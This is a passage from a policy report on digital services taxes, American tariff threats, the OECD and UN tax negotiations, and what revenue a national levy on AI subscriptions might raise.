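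Raising a digital services tax has been riskier than keeping one. In October 2025 the lower house of the French parliament voted to double France's rate to 6 per cent. American officials threatened to retaliate, and the government reportedly decided to leave the increase out of its 2026 budget. Italy did widen its tax from 2025, when its budget law ended an exemption for large companies with less than a certain amount of taxable revenue in Italy. Receipts rose by 40 per cent that year, to €637 million, although some of that must have come from ordinary growth in sales. An Italian newspaper reported in August 2025 that the government was preparing to abolish the tax, but CCIA still listed it as in effect eleven months later.

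Adding AI subscriptions to an existing DST would be more like the French increase than the British standstill. The companies would probably also notice it sooner than they noticed the Italian change, because some of them would be paying the tax for the first time.

### Canada, India, Turkey and Pakistan

Canada's tax became law in 2024 and applied to revenue from 2022 onwards, so companies would have owed several years of tax at once on 30 June 2025. The United States had already requested formal consultations under the North American trade agreement, arguing that the tax was discriminatory. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks and said he would announce a new tariff on Canada within a week. Canada withdrew the tax on 29 June, and the talks resumed.

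Dropping the tax removed one American complaint but brought Canada little lasting relief. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the trade agreement from 25 to 35 per cent, citing the fentanyl trade. In October Trump broke off the talks again, this time over a television advertisement.

India's experience was similar. It ended its 2 per cent tax in 2024, having promised in 2021 to give it up eventually. That repeal came before Trump returned to office, so it cannot have been a response to his second term. India ended its older 6 per cent tax on online advertising in April 2025. By the end of August the United States was charging tariffs of 50 per cent on many Indian goods, half of that because India bought Russian oil. The United States lifted that half in early February 2026 as part of an outline trade deal, and the Supreme Court's ruling ended the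 rest about two weeks later. But that November USTR ruled against India and other countries over manufacturing.

Turkey cut its digital services tax rate to 5 per cent at the start of 2026 and scheduled a second cut, to 2.5 per cent, for 2027. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026) names Turkey and Canada as the two countries that gave in to American pressure, but they gave up very different amounts. Both of Turkey's reduced rates are higher than the UK's 2 per cent, and the tax probably still applies to ChatGPT subscriptions.

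Pakistan suspended its 5 per cent tax for foreign companies in July 2025, the month it was due to begin. The government evidently thought the United States might retaliate even though Pakistan is a small market.

Other countries have promised in trade deals not to introduce a digital services tax (DST). Giardini counts seven such deals, made by Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Malaysia, Thailand, and Switzerland with Liechtenstein. Most of them rule out DSTs that discriminate against American companies, so a country could argue that a neutral tax is allowed. The Swiss text states only an intention. South Korea did not promise to avoid a DST, but it promised that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies, and the United States could see an AI levy with a high revenue threshold as breaking that promise. Indonesia agreed to abolish the tariff lines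 it had created for software and other digital goods, so it has given up the most direct way of charging a customs duty on AI.

Some governments may also have quietly abandoned plans to tax digital services. Giardini uses a global database of digital policy to compare the eight months before and after Trump's February 2025 memorandum on digital taxes. New entries about direct taxes on digital companies fell by more than half, while entries on all kinds of digital policy fell by only about 4 per cent. This is consistent with a chilling effect, although Giardini does not claim to have shown a cause. Budget timing could also explain the drop, because many countries announce tax changes in autumn budgets, and the first period included a whole autumn while the second ended in October.

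### The threat of 100 per cent tariffs

On 26 June 2026 Trump made the largest threat so far. He wrote on social media that European countries were about to introduce digital services taxes on American companies, and that any country that did so would immediately face a 100 per cent tariff on "any and all Goods sent to the United States of America", according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026). The tariff would override existing trade deals.

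The EU had given final approval to its trade deal with the United States only a day earlier. The deal capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026). It did not cover digital taxes, although the EU had promised not to adopt network usage fees, which would make companies such as Netflix pay European telecoms firms for carrying their traffic. Commentary on TaxProf Blog (2026), a website for tax academics, suggested that the post might be an attempt to reopen the subject now that the EU had approved the deal, but that it was probably mostly noise.

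The European Commission defended its members' right to tax digital companies, denied that their existing taxes discriminated against foreign companies and promised to respond quickly to any American action, according to Interia Biznes' *UE zareagowała na groźby USA* (2026). This was firmer than its reply in December 2025, when USTR threatened to penalise European service companies. A spokesperson told Accounting Today at the time that EU rules applied equally to all companies and that talks with the United States would continue.

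It was also unclear which countries the threat covered. Trump complained about taxes that were about to begin, but "any Country that imposes such a Tax" could also describe France or the UK. All five European countries were still charging their taxes in July, and no 100 per cent tariff is known to have followed by early December. Either the threat covered these countries and Trump did not carry it out, or it covered only new taxes and no country has tested it.

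Trump would have struggled to impose such a tariff immediately. The Supreme Court had barred tariffs under the emergency law he used in 2025, the law behind his temporary tariff allowed no more than 15 per cent, and Section 301 requires an investigation first. In *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games*, Herzfeld (2026), a tax law professor, cites the Court's strict reading of the president's tariff powers as a reason to doubt the threat. She notes that earlier threats were empty and that most countries with DSTs "don't seem cowed".

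Her scepticism is reasonable for the short term, but the obstacle is mainly time. USTR can normally finish an investigation within a year, and Section 301 sets no upper limit on the tariff. A country that has not been penalised two months after introducing a tax could still be penalised later.

### Plans in Poland, Germany, Belgium and the EU

Poland would be the most useful test, because it is planning a new tax after an explicit threat. The government added a digital tax to its legislative programme in March 2026. Six days after Trump's post, the digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that work on it would continue (Trela, 2026, *Polska nie wycofa się z podatku cyfrowego. Jest odpowiedź na groźby Trumpa*). His ministry published the draft at the end of July, with a planned start on 1 January 2027 (Korba, *Rząd chce ściągnąć 3% podatku od big techów. Zapłacimy my*).

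Gawkowski described the 3 per cent rate as a compromise that offered a sense of security. The ministry expects the tax to raise about 31.7 billion zlotys over ten years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji chce nowego podatku. Budżet ma zyskać na nim miliardy* (2026). Its official name in the draft, a "compensating tax" on certain services, sounds less like a measure against particular companies than the usual name does.

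The prime minister, Donald Tusk, has been more cautious than his minister. Two weeks after the draft came out, he said the government was still analysing whether to introduce the tax and described the analysis as delicate (Interia Biznes, *Rząd dalej zastanawia się nad podatkiem cyfrowym*, 2026). On 27 November he backed an EU-level digital tax on the largest companies (Money.pl, *Tusk chce podatku dla cyfrowych gigantów. Wskazuje na jedną przeszkodę*, 2026). A Polish tax in January therefore looks unlikely, though the government could still adopt one later.

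A bill for a 3 per cent tax on certain digital services reached Belgium's parliament in June 2026. Germany has put off a 10 per cent levy on large online platforms that its culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, proposed in May 2025.

António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed the EU-wide plan on 21 November. It would cut the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 by nearly €200 billion, about a tenth, and pay for part of the rest with a 3 per cent levy on digital services. The levy would replace a disputed tax on companies, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). Euronews' *EU summit ends in disarray as leaders cling to red lines* (2026) reports that the leaders met on 26 November but did not reach a deal.

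The digital levy was apparently not the main difficulty. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said afterwards that it had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). But every member government has to agree to a new source of EU revenue, and the Commission's first proposal for a digital tax failed in the years after 2018 because some governments opposed it.

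An EU levy would make it harder for the United States to single out Poland, because all 27 members would have adopted the tax. In 2021 USTR drew up separate tariff lists for Austrian, Italian and Spanish goods, so a Polish tax could lead to a tariff on Polish goods alone. But the revenue from an EU levy would go to the EU budget, and Poland would benefit only through lower contributions or higher EU spending.

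None of these plans targets AI. The Polish draft would not cover paid chatbots, and neither would an EU levy modeled on the 2018 proposal, which covered advertising, platforms that connect users, and the sale of user data. If the EU adopted such a levy and avoided a penalty, other countries would learn something about how the US responds to a new tax on technology companies, but much less about how it would respond to a tax that OpenAI and Anthropic had to pay.

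### Brazil

The United States has imposed a 25 per cent tariff on Brazil after a Section 301 case that included digital trade but was not about a digital services tax. USTR opened the case on 15 July 2025, held consultations with Brazil nine months later, and ruled against Brazil on six subjects on 1 June 2026. It announced the tariff on 15 July 2026, and the tariff took effect a week later.

The six subjects have little in common. According to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026), USTR objected to the following:

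| Subject | Main complaint |
|---|---|
| Digital trade and payments | Court orders to remove political content and suspend users; rules favouring Pix, the central bank's instant payment system |
| Tariffs | Lower rates for Mexico and India than for the United States |
| Corruption | A judge's decision to annul evidence from a large bribery investigation |
| Intellectual property | Counterfeits, online piracy and slow drug patents |
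| Ethanol | An 18% tariff; American sales fell from $761m in 2018 to $96m in 2025 |
| Deforestation | Failure to enforce environmental law |

None of these findings concerns a digital tax. Brazil had reportedly delayed a digital tax bill because of trade talks, and the bill was introduced in the same month that USTR opened the case. The delay did not protect Brazil, and USTR's findings do not show whether the bill made things worse. USTR made no finding on two other digital matters, Brazil's limits on sending personal data abroad and a June 2025 decision by Brazil's Supreme Court.

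Because a single tariff covers six complaints, it is impossible to work out how much of it is due to any one of them. If Brazil reformed its payment rules, USTR could still keep the full 25 per cent because of ethanol and deforestation. USTR (2026) emphasised the treatment of social media companies, corruption and illegal logging when it announced the tariff.

The exemptions narrow the tariff's scope. They cover some agricultural, aerospace, pharmaceutical, energy and industrial products, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026). USTR had considered which goods American buyers could not easily get elsewhere and which tariffs might disrupt the wider economy. The exemptions may not last. In November 2026 the United States proposed a 10 per cent tariff on Brazilian aircraft and new charges on sugar, according to Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs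 and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix* (2026). The Brazilian government accused the United States of trying to force changes to Pix and considered retaliating.

The case should worry a government planning an AI levy for two reasons. First, it ended in a tariff that importers have to pay. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first major Section 301 tariff on a single country since the Supreme Court's ruling, so the most recent precedent is harsher than the suspended tariffs of 2021. Second, one complaint was about Pix, a free public service that competes with American payment companies. A government that used its levy to fund a national AI model, and then required banks or schools to offer it, might face the same complaint about the model as well as one about the tax.

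### Taxes on foreign sellers that drew little or no penalty

Many countries tax foreign digital companies without attracting much American attention, most commonly through VAT. More than 100 countries now charge VAT on digital services, according to VATupdate's *Digital Services Taxes State of Play* (2025), which summarizes a Tax Foundation article.

Governments kept extending VAT during the dispute over DSTs. KPMG's *Taxation of the digitalized economy* (2026) lists many changes from May and June 2026 alone. Botswana issued rules requiring foreign sellers of digital services to register once their local sales pass 500,000 pula a year. Morocco opened a website where foreign sellers can register, file and pay. Brazil is replacing several older taxes with a new VAT, and if a foreign seller fails to register, the authorities can collect the tax when the customer's money is converted into foreign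 currency. These rules also apply to AI companies, and some are stricter than anything in a European DST.

USTR investigated Austria's DST and drew up a list of Austrian goods for a tariff, but it opened no such case against Malaysia over its 6 per cent service tax on digital services. Revenue does not explain the difference, because Malaysia's tax raised about $387 million in 2024, nearly three times as much as Austria's. Malaysian companies that sell digital services also have to charge the service tax, whereas Austria's tax applies only to companies above high revenue thresholds, most of them American.

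VAT still carries some risk. Trump complained in February 2025 that it was unfair to American exporters, and Cambodia and Malaysia have had to promise that theirs will not discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". If a country charged a special high rate of VAT on AI subscriptions and nearly all the sellers were American, the United States could call the tax discriminatory in fact, even if local companies paid it too. That argument would be very weak if the country charged its ordinary rate.

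Some developing countries have instead widened their income tax to cover foreign companies that have many local customers but no office. Tax lawyers say such a company has a "significant economic presence". Kenya treats 10 per cent of a foreign company's Kenyan online sales as profit and taxes that profit at 30 per cent. On a $20 AI subscription, the assumed profit is $2 and the tax is 60 cents, the same as under a 3 per cent DST. Nigeria and Colombia have similar rules.

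American companies dislike these rules, and CCIA calls them discriminatory in the same way as DSTs. Yet Kenya has not faced a Section 301 case over its tax, and it has continued to add others. On 24 June 2026, two days before Trump's threat, its president signed a law that requires local customers to withhold tax from fees they pay to foreign card networks, the largest of which, Visa and Mastercard, are American.

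| Tax | Do local companies pay it too? | American response | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT on digital services | Yes | Complaints; promises in two trade deals | Neutral scope |
| Malaysia's service tax | Yes | Promise not to discriminate | Neutral scope |
| Kenya's tax on assumed profit | They pay ordinary income tax | Complaints from industry | Small market |
| India's advertising tax, 2016–25 | No | No Section 301 case of its own | Early start |

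Neutral scope is the most convincing explanation, because it protected VAT in both large and small countries. It also helps that American states charge sales tax in a similar way. Some states now go further. TaxProf Blog notes that Illinois enacted several new digital taxes in June 2026, less than two weeks before Trump's threat, which weakens the argument that such taxes are a foreign attack on American business.

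A small market probably helps a country keep its tax, but this effect is hard to separate from that of the tax's form. Kenya's market is small, but its tax is also part of its income tax law, which makes it look less like a special charge on technology companies. Pakistan also has a modest market, yet it suspended its tax. The difference may be that Pakistan introduced a separate tax on foreign sellers during trade talks.

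Starting early helped India keep its advertising tax for nearly nine years, even though the tax applied only to foreign companies, which is the clearest kind of discrimination. India introduced it in 2016, when few governments were arguing about digital taxes. USTR's 2020 case concerned only India's newer and much broader 2 per cent tax. An AI levy introduced in 2027 would not have the advantage of an early start.

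The Kenyan method is the most interesting of these for an importing country, because it raises the same money as a DST and its wording is broad enough to include AI. But it is much harder for middle powers to copy. Kenya has no income tax treaty with the United States, while Canada, the UK, Poland, Australia and South Korea all do. Those treaties contain a permanent establishment rule, so Poland would have to break or renegotiate its treaty to tax profits as Kenya does. Breaking it would give USTR a stronger legal case than the DSTs did.

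### Why the absence of tariffs is weak evidence

Five European countries have charged DSTs for years without incurring a retaliatory tariff, but five cases are too few to rule out a serious risk. If each country had independently faced a 45 per cent chance of a penalty, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance that all five would escape. The cases were not independent either, because the five countries settled with the United States together, so they are weaker evidence for other countries than five separate disputes would be.

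The countries that gave way are a bigger problem for the reassuring view, because they may be the ones that faced genuine threats. If the United States would punish five of ten countries with a DST, and those five recognised the danger and withdrew their taxes, an observer would see five remaining taxes and no tariffs, even though half the original threats were genuine. The threat against Canada may well have been genuine. Canada sent about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, compared with less than a tenth for France, so Trump could do it much more harm and it had more reason to believe him.

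Poland is closer to France in this respect, with only about 3 per cent of its exports going directly to the United States. However, it relies on American troops and weapons for its defence much more than France does, so the United States could put pressure on it without threatening its trade.

If the United States had used its general tariffs of 2025 to punish DSTs, countries with a DST should have faced higher rates than countries without one.

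| Country | DST in August 2025? | General US tariff in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | 10% |
| France, Italy, Spain, Austria | Yes | 15% |
| Poland, Germany | No | 15% |
| Canada | Withdrawn in June | 35%, outside the trade agreement |
| Switzerland | No | 39% |
| India | Repealed in April | 50% by the end of the month |

Tariff rates were not consistently higher for countries with a DST, and EU members faced the same rate whether or not they had one. Trade balances, Russian oil and other disputes evidently mattered more. The comparison cannot rule out a small effect, and EU members share a single trade policy, which made it awkward to set separate rates for them. But it suggests that keeping a DST was not a major reason for a high tariff in 2025, and that dropping one gave little protection.

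An AI levy would also be new, while most of the reassuring cases involve taxes that have been in place for years. All five European taxes began by January 2021. Of the countries whose taxes were due to take effect in 2025 or later, Canada withdrew its tax two days after Trump broke off talks, Pakistan suspended its tax at the start, and Poland is hesitating. Governments find it easier to defend a tax that already funds spending than to introduce one under threat, and the United States has more to gain by stopping a tax before other countries copy it.

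The United States could react even more strongly to a tax on AI because of its interest in the technology. The UK, Japan and South Korea signed technology agreements with the United States in 2025 that include a commitment to promote AI innovation and adoption. As Giardini describes it, the wording is too general to prohibit a tax on AI, but American negotiators could cite it against one. The UK kept its DST partly by not changing it, and amending it to cover ChatGPT and Claude would reopen a question that its trade deal had avoided.

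## Talks on reallocating taxing rights at the OECD and the UN

A levy on AI would be much less likely to provoke trade retaliation if the United States had already agreed that other countries could tax its technology companies. It agreed to something similar in talks at the OECD in 2021 but pulled out in 2025. The United Nations is negotiating a separate tax treaty, due in 2027, and the United States has left those talks too.

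### How Amount A would share out profits

The main part of Pillar One, the OECD plan, was a new taxing right called Amount A. It would apply to corporate groups in most industries with more than €20 billion of worldwide revenue and a profit margin above 10 per cent. Existing rules would still decide who taxes profit up to that margin. Countries where the group has customers would share the right to tax a quarter of the profit above it, in proportion to the group's sales in each country, even if it had no office there.

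For a group with revenue R and profit P, a country with a share s of its sales and a corporate tax rate t would collect:

t × s × 0.25 × (P − 0.10 × R)

If the part in brackets is negative, the country collects nothing.

Suppose a group makes a profit of €30 billion on revenue of €100 billion. The formula excludes the first €10 billion of profit, and market countries may tax a quarter of the remaining €20 billion, or €5 billion. A country with €3 billion of the group's sales, or 3 per cent, may tax €150 million of that profit, which yields €37.5 million at a 25 per cent rate. A 3 per cent DST on the same sales would yield €90 million.

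Amount A would raise more than the DST only if the group's margin were above 58 per cent, or above 73 per cent at Poland's 19 per cent tax rate. This comparison slightly understates what Amount A would raise, because it would also cover drug makers and luxury brands that owe no DST. But countries would also have to give up some tax on their own large companies. Hebous and colleagues put the scheme's scope at fewer than 100 groups and less than 2 per cent of global profits.

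### What the formula would collect from AI companies

Anthropic would easily pass the revenue test, with about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but it made an operating loss, so no country would collect anything from it. Even in its profitable second quarter, its 8 per cent margin was below the threshold. OpenAI is further from the threshold because its losses are larger. The draft treaty would also have kept a newly profitable AI company out for some time, because a group entering the scheme needed an average margin above 10 per cent over five years.

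Amount A would raise less than a 3 per cent levy on sales, but it is closer to how a tax on rent should work. In the earlier example, a model costs $10 billion to train, sells for two years and costs $4 billion a year to run. If sales are $12 billion a year, the owner earns $1.85 billion of rent and reports a profit of $3 billion each year. Ignoring the €20 billion threshold, and assuming every country charged 25 per cent tax, Amount A would raise about $112 million a year, compared with $360 million from a worldwide levy. If sales fall to $10.15 billion a year, the rent disappears and Amount A raises only about $8 million, while the levy still raises $305 million.

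The result is different for a profitable conglomerate that also sells AI. Suppose it makes a profit of €90 billion on revenue of €300 billion, including a loss of €10 billion on AI revenue of €20 billion. The formula uses the group's totals, so market countries may tax €15 billion, or 5 cents for each euro of sales. At a 25 per cent rate, a country would collect 1.25 cents on each euro its residents spent on the conglomerate's AI, even though the AI loses money. It would collect nothing on a euro spent on Claude. The AI losses also reduce what every country gets, because without the AI business the taxable amount would be €18 billion.

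Under a special rule in the draft, Amount A would apply to a separately reported business line that passed both tests by itself, even if the group's overall margin was too low. Commentators expected this rule to cover Amazon's cloud business at a time when thin retail margins lowered Amazon's overall margin. The rule would not cover an AI division that made a loss.

Amount A would have reallocated the right to tax about $15.5 billion of Nvidia's profit from the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, even counting only profit after tax. Little of that profit would have been allocated to countries that only subscribe to AI services, because Amount A assigns profit to the country of a product's final buyer, and the final buyer of an AI chip is usually a company with a data centre.

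### The 2021 bargain and the treaty nobody signed

The United States had a strong reason to accept Amount A: to get rid of DSTs. The OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023) lists preventing their spread among the plan's purposes. Under the deal of 8 October 2021, market countries would gain Amount A and withdraw their DSTs, and no member that joined would introduce a new one before the end of 2023. The tax news site Regfollower (2021) reports that 136 members joined and four stayed out: Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

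European countries that already had a DST could keep collecting it under their separate settlement with Washington. They promised that once Amount A began, companies could subtract from their new tax bills any DST they had paid since 2022 beyond what they would have owed under Amount A. In the example above, the credit would be €52.5 million a year. Amount A never began, so no government has had to give the credit, and the settlement expired in mid-2024.

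In July 2023, 138 countries agreed to extend the pause on new DSTs by a year, but Canada refused to join them. Tax Journal's *OECD welcomes 'historic agreement' on two-pillar solution* reports that the extension depended on at least 30 countries signing the treaty by the end of 2023, and that those countries had to be home to at least 60 per cent of the parent companies it covered. The OECD published a draft that October but never opened it for signature, so the condition was not met.

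The draft could not take effect without the United States. It divided 999 points among countries, roughly according to how many of the affected groups were based in each, and required ratification by countries with at least 600 points. The United States had 486, which left 513 for everyone else. US ratification would also have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and Amount A had far less support than that. Other governments were reluctant to finish a deal that the United States might never join, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

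The rules were also extremely complicated. Alvarez & Marsal's *Taxing the Digitalized Economy* (2026) notes that negotiators had broadly agreed on the main principles, including which groups to cover and how to avoid double taxation, but got stuck on technical details and political priorities. In January 2025, they were still working on a final package, according to the OECD's *Pillar One update* (2025). On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States.

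### Section 899 and the American exemption from Pillar Two

Pillar Two, the 15 per cent minimum tax, had got much further, and dozens of countries had made it law. If a large multinational pays less than 15 per cent on its profit in a country, that country can collect the difference. If that country does not, the parent company's country can do so under the "income inclusion rule". If neither does, other countries where the group has staff and assets can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". American politicians particularly disliked the undertaxed profits rule because it could let a foreign government tax profits that an American company had earned at home.

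In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill containing Section 899, which would have raised American taxes on people and companies from countries with taxes it called "unfair", including the undertaxed profits rule and digital services taxes. A French investor who paid 15 per cent tax on American dividends would have paid 20 per cent in the first year and five percentage points more each later year, up to a limit. European investors hold trillions of dollars of American shares and bonds, so Section 899 was a far larger threat than the 2021 tariffs on cosmetics and handbags.

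Within about five weeks, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, which they called a "side-by-side" arrangement. The OECD's secretary-general welcomed the agreement in a statement of 28 June reproduced by Regfollower. In return for the exemption, Congress dropped Section 899. On 5 January 2026 all 147 members of the OECD's negotiating forum, the Inclusive Framework, agreed on a detailed version. Each country keeps the first right to tax profits earned within its own borders, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*.

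The G7 deal did not require any country to give up its DST, even though Section 899 had also targeted DSTs. Canada withdrew its DST a day later, but it did so to restart trade talks.

The exemption costs AI-importing countries very little, because Pillar Two raises the tax on profits where companies book them and moves almost none of it to the countries where their customers live. In the example of the designer in Warsaw, the Irish subsidiary makes a profit of 40 cents a month. A 15 per cent minimum tax on that is 6 cents, which Ireland collects with or without the exemption.

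### Where the OECD talks stand in late 2026

Once governments settled their dispute over Pillar Two, the global minimum tax, they could return to digital taxation. Members of the G20 group of large economies had already said in October 2025 that a solution on the minimum tax would help "a constructive dialogue" on the digital economy, according to the accounting firm EY (2025).

Nobody seems to expect Amount A to return unchanged. In January 2026 Benjamin Angel, the European Commission's director for direct tax, said all sides were still willing to negotiate but the result "would probably be different" (Bloomberg Tax, *EU Sees Reopened OECD Digital Tax Talks Departing From Old Plan*, 2026). The tax researcher Michael Motala treats Pillar One as effectively shelved and wants the G7 to create a successor (Motala, in *G7 France*).

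Progress since then has been slow. In April leading members of the Inclusive Framework wanted to resume the talks, partly to avoid "harmful unilateral measures", according to EY (2026). In May the G7 finance ministers, including the American one, said they expected a "shared understanding of challenges" by the end of the year. Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) reports that they also expected a progress report from the OECD by then. In late October the Framework's members asked the OECD to draw up a plan for continuing the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

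Governments now have a plan for further work and a shared understanding of the problem, which is much less than they had in 2021, when they had agreed on thresholds, a formula and a pause on new taxes. The main encouraging sign is that the United States signed the G7 statement, but it has not said it would accept any new taxing right.

The talks give governments a reason to put off their own taxes. In September 2026, EU officials ruled out an EU-wide tax on technology companies and said they wanted to exhaust global efforts first, according to *الاتحاد الأوروبي يتردد بشأن ضريبة عمالقة التكنولوجيا وسط ضغوط أمريكية وفرنسية* (2026), from the Yemeni news site المنتصف نت. But two months later, EU leaders were discussing a digital levy because they needed money for the budget.

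### The UN tax convention

African governments have long complained that rich countries dominate the OECD's tax work. They want multinationals to pay tax where they do business (Fabricius 2026, *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax*). In 2022 Nigeria, acting for the African countries at the UN, proposed moving this work there, where every country has an equal vote. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved terms for negotiating a tax convention by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions.

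Brazil voted in favour, but most middle powers did not. Canada, the UK, Australia and South Korea voted against, as did the United States, while Poland and the other EU members abstained. The United States walked out of the first meeting in February 2025 and invited others to follow, but none did.

UN negotiators have three years and nine sessions to write a framework convention and two protocols, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). One protocol deals with tax disputes and the other with cross-border services, including digital ones. The General Assembly is due to receive the final texts in late 2027, and countries would then have to ratify them.

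Governments discussed drafts of all three agreements in New York from 3 to 13 August 2026, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). A newer draft of the convention was ready for the sixth session, in Nairobi, which was due to start just after 28 November (Center for Economic and Social Rights, *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*; Tax Justice Network, *Tax Justice in Nairobi*, 2026). The process is on schedule, but Fabricius warned in September that it had not resolved the fundamental differences between countries.

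The services protocol is the important one for AI. The UN's *Subject of Protocol II* (2025) gives its subject as income from cross-border services "in an increasingly digitalized and globalized economy", a description broad enough to include subscriptions and metered access. The official who presented the protocol told delegates that it would create new, flexible grounds for taxing services that companies perform remotely, according to a UN transcript.

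*The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (2026), from ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries, describes the July draft as a standalone treaty of 21 articles. Much of it resembles the UN's model tax treaty, which countries can copy when negotiating with each other.

Article 12B, which the UN added to its model tax treaty in 2021, gives an idea of what such a right might be worth. It lets the customer's country tax automated digital services, including cloud computing, even if the seller has no permanent establishment there. The two countries negotiate the rate, and the UN's commentary suggests 3 or 4 per cent of the payment. A company can choose instead to pay ordinary corporate tax on a deemed local profit, which is 30 per cent of its profit margin multiplied by its local sales.

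The table applies the three methods to €3 billion of local sales. It assumes a 25 per cent corporate tax rate, a 3 per cent rate under Article 12B, and a company that picks the cheaper option.

| Company's worldwide profit margin | Amount A | Article 12B | 3% DST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | €0 | €0 | €90m |
| 8% | €0 | €18m | €90m |
| 30% | €37.5m | €67.5m | €90m |
| 60% | €94m | €90m | €90m |

Article 12B has no 10 per cent threshold, so it raises money as soon as a company is profitable. It would still collect nothing from an AI company that reports losses and chooses to pay on its profit.

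The final protocol could look quite different, because negotiators disagree about basic questions. According to another UN transcript, Liechtenstein's delegate warned that withholding tax on gross income can take too much because it ignores the seller's costs. The delegate also asked for the freedom to leave individual tax treaties out of the protocol.

The draft protocol contains a "subject to tax rule", which is meant to stop companies from using low-tax countries to escape tax where their customers are. In *Input for WS II on Taxation of Services* (2026), South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, wants the protocol to fix the minimum tax rate that triggers the rule, because a small country bargaining alone might have to accept a very low one.

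It is also uncertain whether the protocol will cover DSTs, a question debated in August 2025 (Latif, 2025, *Key Issues in UNFCITC Protocol I*). If it does, a country that joins might have to choose between its DST and the new taxing right. Otherwise, the country might be able to charge both, and companies would complain of paying twice on the same sales.

### What a treaty without the United States could do

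A treaty binds only the countries that join it. Whatever the UN adopts, Poland's tax treaty with the United States will stay in force, and its permanent establishment rule will still protect an American company that sells directly to Polish customers from Polish tax on its profits. At the August session, some governments supported a duty to renegotiate tax treaties to match the convention, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. Even if Poland accepted such a duty, the United States could refuse to renegotiate.

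The designer in Warsaw buys Claude from an Irish subsidiary, so Poland's treaty with Ireland protects the payment. If Poland and Ireland both joined the protocol, Poland might be able to tax the payment without breaking its treaty with the United States. But Anthropic could move its Polish contracts to the American parent. Ireland would also have little reason to agree, and under the opt-outs that Liechtenstein wants, Ireland could join the protocol but leave out its treaty with Poland.

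Brazil, by contrast, has no income tax treaty with the United States, so it is already free to tax American companies' income from services. The protocol would add little to its rights over them.

The protocol would offer even less protection against tariffs, because USTR is unlikely to give much weight to a treaty that the United States refused to negotiate. American companies are still paying attention to it, and the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group in Washington, sent the UN its *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol* (2026) two weeks after the August session.

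### Is multilateral cover worth waiting for?

Acting together can help protect countries from retaliation. If fifty countries adopt the same tax under one treaty, the United States cannot easily claim that any of them designed it to hurt American companies. Tariffs on all fifty would also cost American importers far more than tariffs on one. In 2021, the OECD talks gave countries with digital services taxes (DSTs) some protection from tariffs.

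But Section 899 is strong evidence that wide agreement is not enough. The undertaxed profits rule was part of a plan that more than 130 countries had accepted and the Biden administration had supported. The House still voted to punish countries for applying it, and their governments gave way. The forced-labour tariffs of 2026 are further evidence that the United States is willing to confront a large group of countries. The protection in 2021 depended on American consent, which neither set of talks can now secure.

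In the G7 deal, the other governments made concessions but kept most of the minimum tax, including the right to collect it on profits earned at home, and avoided Section 899. A country that had introduced such a rule alone would probably have had to drop all of it. Acting together may therefore get governments better terms, even if they still have to make concessions.

Waiting for the talks to finish also loses revenue. A country with €3 billion of taxable sales forgoes €450 million if it delays a 3 per cent DST for five years. If the talks then produce something like Amount A, it will collect €37.5 million a year from a company with a 30 per cent margin, so it will never catch up with a country that charged the DST from the start. The five European countries that kept their DSTs during the talks collected billions of dollars, while those that held off, hoping for a share of Amount A, received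 nothing.

For AI, the cost of waiting is smaller today because sales are still modest, but it will rise as sales grow. Neither set of talks is likely to produce usable taxing rights over American AI companies before 2030, because the UN texts still need ratification and the OECD has no new formula to ratify.

A government unwilling to wait could pass a levy that ends automatically when an international agreement takes effect, as seven countries promised for their digital services taxes in 2021. It would give up little by making this promise if no agreement came. It should not follow Canada in backdating the levy to cover the years of waiting. If no agreement comes, Hebous and colleagues expect a patchwork of overlapping national taxes, with more paperwork and double taxation. An AI levy would add to that patchwork, particularly where a country already taxes the same payment in another way.

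## Weighing levy revenue against tariff losses

A government can forecast the revenue from an AI levy much better than it can forecast an American tariff. The levy would raise a modest amount every year, while the tariff might never come but could cost many times as much. The best guide to the revenue is what digital services taxes (DSTs) have raised so far.

### What digital services taxes have raised

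The UK has the clearest official record. The UK government reports that its digital services tax raised almost 40 per cent more in 2021–22 than officials had forecast before it began. Receipts have since grown about two and a half times, to £944 million in 2025–26, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025) reports that the UK's fiscal watchdog expects £1.4 billion in 2030–31. Even so, the tax provided only about 0.1 per cent of the £966.4 billion that HMRC collected in 2025–26.

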